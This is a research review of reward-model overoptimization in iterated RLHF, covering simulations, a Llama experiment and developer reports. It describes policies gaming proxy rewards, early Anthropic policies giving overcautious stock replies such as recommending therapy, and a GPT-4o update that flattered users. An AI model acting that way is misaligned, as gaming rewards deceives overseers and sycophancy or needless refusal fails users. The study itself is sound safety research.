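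This argument doesn't carry over exactly to ordinary RLHF, because comparisons don't fix the average score. A policy might raise its later score by making the reward model give higher scores overall instead of by writing better responses. Foresight is also not safe in itself because, as Gauthier and colleagues note, the exact term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model toward overrating them.

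Their practical method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), uses a simpler correction. With numerical labels, it adds a multiple of

(gold reward − r) × squared length of r's gradient

to the score, where the gradient is taken with respect to the reward model's parameters. This always penalizes overrated responses and favors underrated ones, but it requires the gold reward of every response under consideration. A second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If that update lowered a response's score from 3.0 to 2.8, the method treats the response as overrated.

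The derivation assumes that the reward model's training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and has a single minimum. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. In one simulation, the loss curved downward in at least one direction at all 81 points the researchers checked. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one that used the full curvature, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

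### How correct labels can lead past the best response

Gauthier and colleagues use the term alignment collapse for a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces those errors. This can happen even when the labels are correct. One explanation they give is that by the time retraining has corrected one overestimate, the policy has shifted to responses that the reward model has not yet learned to score accurately.

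Their simplest simulation shows another way the loop can fail. A response is a point in 50 dimensions, and its gold reward is 10 × exp(−0.3 × squared distance from a target). The target lies 3.46 units from the origin. The reward model is linear, so it can't represent the peak at the target. A penalty of 0.1 times the squared distance from the origin replaces the KL penalty. Over 300 rounds, the ordinary policy moved further and further along dimensions that should have stayed at zero, and its gold reward fell.

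The researchers also analyze an idealized version in which the policy finds the best response to the current reward model in every round. The problem appears even in the most favorable case, where the reward model initially points exactly toward the target. The table shows the policy as it moves outward.

| Distance from origin | Reward model's score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
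| 3.46 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| 4.40 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 4.99 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The reward model scores the response too low in every row but the last, so each correct label makes the model's slope steeper and moves the policy further out, past the target. The process stops only when the score is exactly right, and by then gold reward has halved. More labels for the same response would change nothing, because the reward model already scores it correctly. It has not learned that a shorter distance would be better.

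*Performative Prediction* (2020) calls such an end point performatively stable and proves that retraining converges to one under conditions that include strong convexity. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the stable policies repeated retraining is meant to reach can be suboptimal.

With the FPO correction at the strength used in the simulation, the same calculation gives a resting point of about 3.3 and a gold reward of 9.9. Beyond the target, gold reward would fall while the linear score kept rising, so the correction pulls the policy back.

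### What prevented collapse in a larger simulation

The main simulation has 10 dimensions and a neural reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units. Gold reward again reaches its maximum of 10 at a target point. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps and then generates five new responses, which are labeled with their exact gold rewards. The reward model trains on the 50 responses from the latest ten rounds.

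The ordinary policy first approached the target, then drifted away and settled at a lower gold reward. The policy with the FPO correction came close to the target. This pattern held across five random seeds. The ordinary run compounds in the sense used earlier, because each round starts from the previous round's policy and adds to its losses, but only until the policy settles.

Two changes that did not involve foresight also helped ordinary training. Widening the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping all past responses let the ordinary policy approach the target even with 32-unit layers, but keeping only the latest 1, 50 or 500 did not reliably prevent collapse.

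These results fit the linear example. The latest 50 responses come from only ten rounds, over which the policy changes little. The random variation in responses also shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001 during the run, so late in training these 50 are nearly identical. The reward model can learn from them how good the current response is, but very little about which direction would improve it. Even the latest 500 responses cover only 100 of the 4,000 rounds. The full history includes responses from the policy's whole path, and a larger network can represent the peak more accurately.

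The reward model's slow learning could also contribute to the collapse. The theory assumes that the reward model fully adapts to each policy, whereas in the simulation it keeps learning gradually. Gauthier and colleagues varied the network's size and the amount of data, but they report no test with more reward-model training per round. Such a test would separate the effect of the delay from that of the missing term.

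### The language-model test

Gauthier and colleagues also tested FPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight responses to one prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. A frozen copy of the original Llama wrote another response to the same prompt and supplied the label comparing the two. The reward model had already learned from human preferences, and only its last layer kept training. In the corrected runs, the researchers added an FPO correction to each score before choosing a response.

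The researchers then had a larger open model, Qwen3.5-9B, compare the answers the policies gave to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with gold rewards vs. ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs. ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
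| FPO with gold rewards vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% is a clear difference, but the comparison is uneven. FPO with gold rewards used the gold model's scores for all eight candidates to choose a response, while ordinary training used the gold model only to label the response already chosen. That extra information should improve results even if steering doesn't matter. A fairer control would give ordinary training the same eight scores as extra training data for its reward model.

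Lookahead FPO needs no extra judgments, so it is the better test of the idea. It correctly estimated whether the reward model was overrating a candidate 93% of the time. The correction changed which response was chosen in 224 of the 500 rounds. But counting ties as half a win reduces its win rate to 52.5%. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. All the policies come from a single seed, so another training run could easily change a difference this small.

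The gold reward is also unusual because it is a constant plus the average log probability per token that the original Llama gives the response, kept within fixed limits. The policy starts from the same Llama model, so the correction with gold rewards favors text to which the starting policy assigns high probability. The correction may have worked partly like a KL penalty, by keeping the policy close to where it began.

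Some of the gain may come from caution. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the ordinary policy correctly answered that none do, while FPO with gold rewards declined to answer. Declining avoids false statements, which the judge was instructed to penalize, including errors like the ordinary policy's claim in another example that people use only about 2% of their brain at any given time. Average scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed near 49% for all three policies, so there is no sign that the correction damaged general ability.

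Gauthier and colleagues do not report gold reward for each round of this experiment, and they compare the trained policies only with one another. The results therefore don't show whether the ordinary policy improved and then declined, or whether training made it worse than the original Llama. They call the experiment a proof of concept. It ran on a laptop, with responses of at most 32 tokens during training, and provides little evidence about whether a large system would collapse.

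### Reweighting the original comparisons

Carrying the policy forward did not lead to collapse in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. They reweighted the original comparisons using a form of importance weighting that they call off-policy corrected reward modeling. Training with three stages of this method took 653 minutes, about a fifth longer than the 549 minutes for ordinary PPO.

One run with a 1-billion-parameter policy continued for five stages. Its win rate against the dataset's summaries was 59.7% with ordinary PPO, then 68.6%, 71.7%, 74.4% and 74.9% with two to five stages. The gains shrank, but the win rate never fell. In a separate test, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy kept most of the variety in its responses. Twenty responses to a prompt fell into an average of 11.9 groups with different meanings after PPO and 11.3 after three stages.

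The last gain in that run, 0.5 points, is too small to interpret from one seed. As Ackermann and colleagues increased how strongly the weights varied, step by step, the win rate went from 74.3% to 70.0% and back to 74.3%. A real effect would probably be smoother, so runs may differ by several points by chance alone. Retraining may also contribute little to the improvement, since the moving KL penalty alone did nearly as well as the full two-stage method.

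The strongest evidence for the weighting itself comes from a small simulation with two-dimensional responses and a reward model with four hidden units. Ordinary PPO raised the true reward and then lowered it. With full-strength weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. Evidently, a reward model too simple to be accurate everywhere can still guide the policy if it is accurate near the policy's current responses. Unlike the linear model of Gauthier and colleagues, this reward model learned from responses spread over a wide area, so it could also learn which directions were better.

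Full-strength weights are harder to use with language models. The paper's upper bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a tenfold increase in that weight requires roughly 100 times as many comparisons to keep the same bound. This is a good reason to make the weights nearly equal, as the researchers did, but doing so removes most of the correction.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method from *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024), which retrains the reward model on the policy's own responses with artificial labels. In their version, the policy writes ten responses to a prompt, and a program groups them by meaning. If the largest group has at least four members, the program labels a response from it as better than one from another group. This method did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons, for example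 72.8% against 80.5% on summaries with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The labels can reinforce errors directly, because a mistake the policy makes often enough is labeled as the better response.

Accurate labels can also reinforce the reward model's errors if the policy's better responses share a bias. Hahm and colleagues found that iterated RLHF did not fix this problem without lowering response quality.

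### Why the results disagree

Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimization decreases over training rounds, at least when the policy is reset. The table compares their setup with the others in this section.

| | Wolf's four rounds | 10-dimensional simulation | Llama test | Reweighted comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds or stages | 4 | 4,000 | 500 | 2 to 5 |
| New labels per round | 1,000 | 5 | 1 | None |
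| Data for each reward-model update | All rounds, a sample of them, or the latest | Latest 50 responses | Latest 4 comparisons | All original comparisons |
| Reward model | 70 or 160 million parameters, retrained from the base model | Two layers of 32 units, updated continuously | Last layer only, updated continuously | Whole model, retrained |
| Policy | Reset, carried forward or in between | Carried forward | Carried forward | Carried forward |
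| Outcome | Improves with a reset, fails when carried forward | Settles below the best gold reward | Loses to the corrected policies | Improves |

Whether the policy is reset between rounds explains much of the disagreement. Gauthier and colleagues never reset the policy, so losses stored in its weights could build up, and Wolf and colleagues also got poor results when they carried it forward. But carrying the policy forward worked for Ackermann and colleagues, and for Asghari and colleagues once they had stabilized the updates.

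The amount of data kept is the next most likely cause. The 10-dimensional simulation collected 20,000 labels, five times as many as a four-round run by Wolf and colleagues, but used only the latest 50 at a time. Keeping all the labels was enough to prevent collapse. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results with all the comparisons, though the latest 1,000 were enough for improvement if they reset the policy. Their carried-forward runs used a sample of 1,000 comparisons from all rounds, so it is unclear whether using all of them would have kept those runs from failing.

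The capacity a reward model needs depends on what it has to learn. A network with 32-unit layers is too small to learn one peak in 10 dimensions, but one with 256-unit layers does well. In the Llama test, training adjusted only the reward model's last layer, so its score was a linear function of fixed features, much as in the simulation where collapse is easiest to produce. Retraining the whole reward model gives it more ways to correct its errors, but developers still can't be sure that it is flexible enough, because nobody knows how complicated human preferences are.

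The number of rounds is the hardest difference to interpret because the rounds vary so much in length. A round has 6,000 PPO steps in Wolf and colleagues' work and 15 gradient steps in the simulation. Shorter rounds give the policy less time to exploit each reward model, which should help. But Ackermann and colleagues got worse results when they retrained more often, possibly because the part of PPO that predicts rewards had to relearn each time the reward model changed. Four rounds are also too few to rule out a slow decline that would appear after forty.

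An experiment to settle the question could use the gold-model setup of Wolf and colleagues for at least 20 rounds. It would vary whether the policy is reset or carried forward between rounds, whether the reward model is trained on all comparisons or only the latest, and whether that model is retrained in full or only in its last layer. Every run would receive the same number of labels and stop each round near its peak, so that a bad first round could not decide the outcome. The researchers would plot gold reward against distance from the original policy in every round.

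The most informative runs would carry the policy forward, keep all comparisons and retrain the whole reward model. If gold reward still fell over successive rounds, and lookahead FPO prevented the fall without extra gold labels, the missing steering term would be a serious problem for ordinary iterated RLHF. If gold reward fell only in runs with little data or a restricted reward model, developers could avoid the loop by keeping old comparisons and using a larger reward model.

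## What developers report from training in several rounds

Companies have used repeated rounds, with people as annotators, to train much larger models than those in most of the experiments. Their reports are the main evidence about real products. Unlike the experimenters, however, developers have no gold reward, so they can measure quality at only a few points, usually by asking people or another model to compare versions. Few developers also train a control model with the same number of labels but without repeated rounds, so an improvement may come from better data or a better training recipe rather than from the repetition.

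### Anthropic's weekly updates

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated a 52-billion-parameter assistant roughly once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest policies and chose the better of two responses at each turn. The researchers added these comparisons to the old ones, then trained new preference models (their name for reward models) and new policies from scratch. Wolf and colleagues later got their best results with the same combination of pooled comparisons and a reset policy.

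The aim was to make the preference models more accurate on high-scoring responses. Models trained on helpfulness comparisons predicted the crowdworkers' choices with accurate probabilities overall, but they were right less often when both responses scored highly. Good responses are harder to tell apart, and the early data contained few of them. New comparisons did not remove the difficulty. The final preference model, trained on all the data, correctly predicted 74% of choices between the original model's responses, 70% between best-of-n responses (usually best-of-16), and 67% between responses from the weekly policies.

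Bai and colleagues tested when a policy starts to exploit its preference model. They split the comparisons collected before the weekly updates into two halves and trained a preference model on each. They then optimized a policy against one model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for optimization gave higher scores. The second model is a weak substitute for a gold reward because both halves came from the same crowdworkers. The two models can therefore share mistakes, which the policy may have begun to exploit before the scores diverged.

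For much of training, the preference model's score rose roughly linearly with the distance d. Bai and colleagues guessed that this kind of linear relationship might be an upper limit on the reward possible at a given KL. Later theoretical work proved a limit of that form for rewards that are close to normally distributed. A linear rise in the proxy reward does not show where human ratings peak.

Crowdworkers' choices between saved versions of the policy are a more direct check. The policy's ratings from crowdworkers improved during training, but significantly less than the preference model predicted. Part of the gap came from a difference in what was measured, not from overoptimization. The prediction was based on single replies to conversations that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policy. When the researchers scored those conversations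 instead, much of the gap disappeared. The formula that converts scores into win rates may also overstate large differences. If A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 above C, the formula predicts that A beats B 88% of the time and C 98% of the time, but people may prefer A to C less often than that.

The weekly policies were clearly better than earlier ones, but they also had about 20% more comparisons and improved training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore tested two policies, each trained with about 44,000 comparisons. One used only comparisons of the original model's responses, and the other used comparisons drawn equally from the original model, best-of-n choices and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

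This is unusually good evidence from a developer that newer comparisons help more than an equal number of old ones. Each policy went through a single round of training, so the experiment tests the effect of the data rather than of repeated training. The newer labels may have been better only because the group of crowdworkers changed during the project, and the researchers expect that its quality improved. Crowdworkers also supplied both the labels and the final ratings, so their mistakes are treated as correct in the results. They often preferred responses with web links that did not work, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

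One case of overoptimization was obvious without a gold reward. Many policies from an earlier stage of the project gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. These policies scored near the top of the comparison data's range for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. Crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the *more* harmful one each time, so the data taught the preference model what to avoid but contained few examples of good ways to handle such requests. The weekly comparisons covered only helpfulness, so they could not supply these examples. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

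### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of its open model Llama 2-Chat, V1 to V5. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators supplied 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta gathered comparisons of the latest model's responses before each new round. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling, with answers from the latest 70-billion-parameter model. Afterward it also applied PPO to the fine-tuned model before sampling again. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations with a KL penalty, and Meta used results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

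The clearest decline was in V3, which Meta trained only on answers from V2. V3 was better overall but struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all earlier rounds. It reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but it gives no figures, and it noticed the decline in rhyming by reading outputs rather than measuring it.

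*Llama 2* also mentions that each new version started from the base model. If so, V3's trouble with rhyme must have come from its training data rather than from inherited weights, probably because V2's winning answers contained too few good rhymes. Resetting the policy therefore isn't enough to prevent forgetting when the new policy learns by imitating the previous policy's outputs.

Meta looked for overoptimization by scoring its models with a second, more general reward model trained on public comparison data. The two sets of scores had not diverged, and Meta suggests that repeatedly updating its own reward models may have helped. It did not test this by comparing these models with ones trained against a fixed reward model. The check is also limited because Meta's own reward models were trained partly on public comparisons too, so the second model may share some of their mistakes.

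GPT-4 and human raters both judged Llama 2-Chat less favorably against ChatGPT than Meta's reward models did. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters, on a different set of about 4,000 prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, so the two models were about even. The different prompts may explain some of the gap, but a developer with only its own reward model's scores would still have overestimated its lead.

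After RLHF, the model's answers to creative prompts stayed varied, but it gave nearly the same answer each time to a factual question, even at settings that make sampling more random. Wolf and colleagues blamed lost variety for the failure of the policies they carried forward from one round to the next, although this loss does less harm when a question has only one right answer.

### Higher scores and lower human ratings in translation

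*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) is the developer report closest to a gold-reward experiment with a fixed reward model. A Google team trained translation models with two nested loops. In each Grow step, the current policy generated many translations of each sentence. In the Improve steps that followed, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on only the translations that scored above a threshold, and they raised the threshold each time. The next Grow step sampled from the resulting policy. The scores came from Metric X, a model trained to predict human judgments of translations, and this model did not change between rounds.

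The table shows the average score on a German-to-English test, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the second | 83.1 |
| PPO, with data similar to one Grow step | 71.6 |

Repeated best-of-n adds selection pressure in every round because it always picks the highest-scoring sample, whereas filtering by a fixed threshold can stop adding it. If the policy learned its filtered data perfectly, every new translation would already pass, and a second round at the same threshold would change nothing. The second Grow step helped here because the first had not reached its target. The thresholds went as high as 99% of the scoring range, while the average score was still 77.8.

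Human raters then scored translations from 0 to 6. They rated every version trained with ReST above supervised training, but their ranking of the versions differed from Metric X's. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that one Grow step is best by human ratings, even though proxy reward keeps rising with more Grow steps. This is an example of overoptimization, since a further round raised the proxy reward without improving the translations in the raters' judgment.

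The researchers think Metric X became less reliable as the policy's translations moved away from those the metric was trained on, and they recommend collecting new human labels and updating the reward model between Grow steps. They left this for later work, so their results show the problem with a fixed reward model but not whether updating it helps. One variant with a KL penalty got high human ratings, which fits their explanation.

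The published ReST algorithm continues fine-tuning at each threshold as long as the *proxy* reward improves on held-out sentences. This rule can catch a policy that has memorized its training examples, but not one that exploits Metric X, because exploitation also raises the held-out score. A second metric can help reveal such exploitation. PPO's policy lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while ReST's BLEU score did not change.

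### Fifteen generations at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven internally and deployed the next eight to the public, starting in July 2024. The first generation was based on Llama 3.1.

Each cycle starts with data from the model currently in use. Annotators compare responses, rewrite bad ones and flag two common failures, unnecessary refusals and recurring stock phrases. Meta trains reward models on the comparisons and uses them to build a new set of winning responses from recent conversations. It then trains a new chat model in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Meta rebuilds the set of winning responses with each update so that it resembles what the current model writes. For the later versions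 of Llama 2-Chat, it instead kept the best answers from every round.

The researchers take several steps to protect against overoptimization. They discard comparisons in which the two responses differ too much in length or number of emojis, to keep the reward model from learning to favor those features. They also train two kinds of reward model, one that scores each response separately and one that reads both responses together and picks the better. Only the first guides reinforcement learning, but both help choose which version to release. The second model is a limited check on the first, because both learn from the same preference data and start from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

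The final check is a seven-day test that assigns some users to the new model and others to a baseline. Seven of the eight deployed models increased both the breadth of engagement, by up to 8.8%, and its depth, by up to 19.4%. These tests measure engagement directly, so they come close to a gold reward for the narrow question of whether the reward models still predict it. The results show no sign that later rounds were generally harmful. However, a seven-day test can miss slow effects, such as users growing tired of a style, and engagement is only a proxy for what is good for users.

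Nie and colleagues were cautious about learning directly from users' behavior. They trained models to predict reactions such as a thumbs-up or a "love" emoji, but found the underlying data noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two of these predictions, whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and only to select examples for fine-tuning. They consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

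### Alternating methods, and gains that flatten

In the last phase of training described in *Command A* (2025), Cohere fine-tuned the model on best-of-4 choices, trained it on a fixed set of preferences, and then used reinforcement learning on newly written responses. Cohere reports that alternating between fixed and new data avoided regressions and reduced exploitation of the reward model. One plausible reason is that the fixed preferences pull the policy back toward responses that people have judged.

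Developers often report that gains flatten in later rounds, but this alone does not show overoptimization, because the policy may have little left to learn. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trained a language agent with two rounds of rejection sampling, using programs rather than a learned reward model to decide which attempts to keep. The second round pooled the attempts from both. From the final version of the first round to that of the second, success fell from 72.0% to 70.0% in one mode and rose from 63.5% to 68.5% in the other. With 200 test cases and margins of error of about 6 points, neither change is clear. In *Fake it till You Make it* (2025), researchers updated both an image generator and its reward model each round, and after several rounds the reward model was improving only marginally.

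### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

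According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the shift worse, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

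Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. In an invented example, the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the scores 0.15 points toward flattery. With any two of the changes, the candid answer still scores 0.1 points higher, but with all three, the flattering answer scores 0.05 points higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward flattery, however small the difference.

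Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' positive response. It later said that launching was the wrong decision.

The advance test compared models partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up would therefore tend to do well in the test even if its answers were worse. Similarly, the gold-model experiments cannot reveal a mistake that the proxy and the gold model share. The expert testers were useful because their judgment did not depend on the ratings.

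This case shows that a new round can make the reward worse, which Wolf and colleagues' setup rules out because their gold model labeled every round by the same standard. It does not show that overoptimization builds up over rounds. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but each involved new post-training, which starts from a pretrained model, so the sycophancy need not have accumulated in the weights. OpenAI attributes it to changes made in this update. OpenAI did not publish how quality changed during training, so it is unclear whether stopping earlier would have helped.

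OpenAI has since said it will treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before releases and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

### A habit that grew across model generations

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is better evidence of compounding. It traces why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, then rose again with GPT-5.4 and again with GPT-5.5.

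The goblin mentions came from a reward meant to teach ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other responses to the same task. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the others.

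During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins also rose in responses without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only to responses with those instructions. OpenAI describes a loop that can then spread a verbal tic further. Some of the responses rewarded for a playful style contain the tic, so the model writes it more often, and developers use some of the model's responses as examples for fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

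In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI does not report a version of GPT-5.5 trained without either the reused responses or the reward, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the increase.

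The goblins were mostly harmless, but how they spread matters. A model that imitates an earlier model's responses can pick up a habit even if its own training never rewards it. Sycophancy or false confidence could spread in the same way and would be harder to find, because neither can be detected by searching for a single word.

### How practice compares with the experiments

The table compares what the developers reused in each round and how they checked the result.

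| Report | Data or reward | Policy at the start of a round | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | All comparisons pooled | Reset | Crowdworkers compare saved versions |
| *Llama 2* | Comparisons pooled; best answers pooled after V3 | Reset | Second reward model, GPT-4, human raters |
| Gulcehre and colleagues | Reward model unchanged; original data kept | Carried forward | Human raters, BLEU |
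| Nie and colleagues | New reward models; winning responses rebuilt from recent use | New chat model trained each cycle | Two kinds of reward model, user tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Reward signals changed | New post-training | Offline tests, expert testers, user tests |

Anthropic and Meta pooled comparisons across rounds and reset the policy between rounds before Wolf and colleagues tested these choices. Their practice supports the experimental result, but neither company reports trying to carry the policy forward, so they may have reset it for convenience. Other developers keep the reward model fixed, as Google did when it trained Gemma 1.1 with J-BOND.

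In these reports, pooling can mean reusing old comparisons to train the reward model or reusing old winning responses to fine-tune the policy. Comparisons include rejected responses, so they can teach a reward model to penalize a bad habit, whereas fine-tuning on winning responses can only teach the policy to imitate them. Reusing winning responses restored rhyming at Meta and probably spread mentions of goblins at OpenAI. Wolf and colleagues tested only the pooling of comparisons, so their results don't support reusing a model's outputs for fine-tuning.

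Developers also collect comparisons differently. Anthropic used several versions of its policy at once, partly because it worried that RLHF would make the responses too similar. Meta sampled the two responses in each Llama 2 comparison from different versions of the model, and for CharacterFlywheel it drew alternatives from a pool of policies. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, both responses usually shared a bad habit. Comparing different models makes this less likely, which may be one reason developers report fewer failures.

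Shorter training is another likely reason. The KL divergence of Anthropic's policies typically stayed below 100 nats, whereas gold reward in Wolf and colleagues' first round fell below zero only after KL divergence passed about 200 nats. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but developers who stop early and compare saved versions probably avoid the KL divergences at which the small models collapsed.

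The reports do not show how much of the improvement came from retraining the reward model, because each new round usually also brought new prompts and more labels, and often a new training method. Meta, for example, added PPO for the last version of Llama 2-Chat. Anthropic's crowdworkers probably got better at the task. Model size also matters. Larger preference models were harder to exploit in Anthropic's tests, and the policies in its weekly updates were more than 100 times the size of those of Wolf and colleagues. Developers also choose which versions to release and which results to publish, so failed rounds are probably underrepresented.

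A developer could remove most of these confounds by training a second policy in each round, with the same prompts and settings but against the previous round's reward model, and including that policy's responses in the next batch of comparisons. The added cost would be modest, mainly one more training run per round, because annotators already compare several versions.
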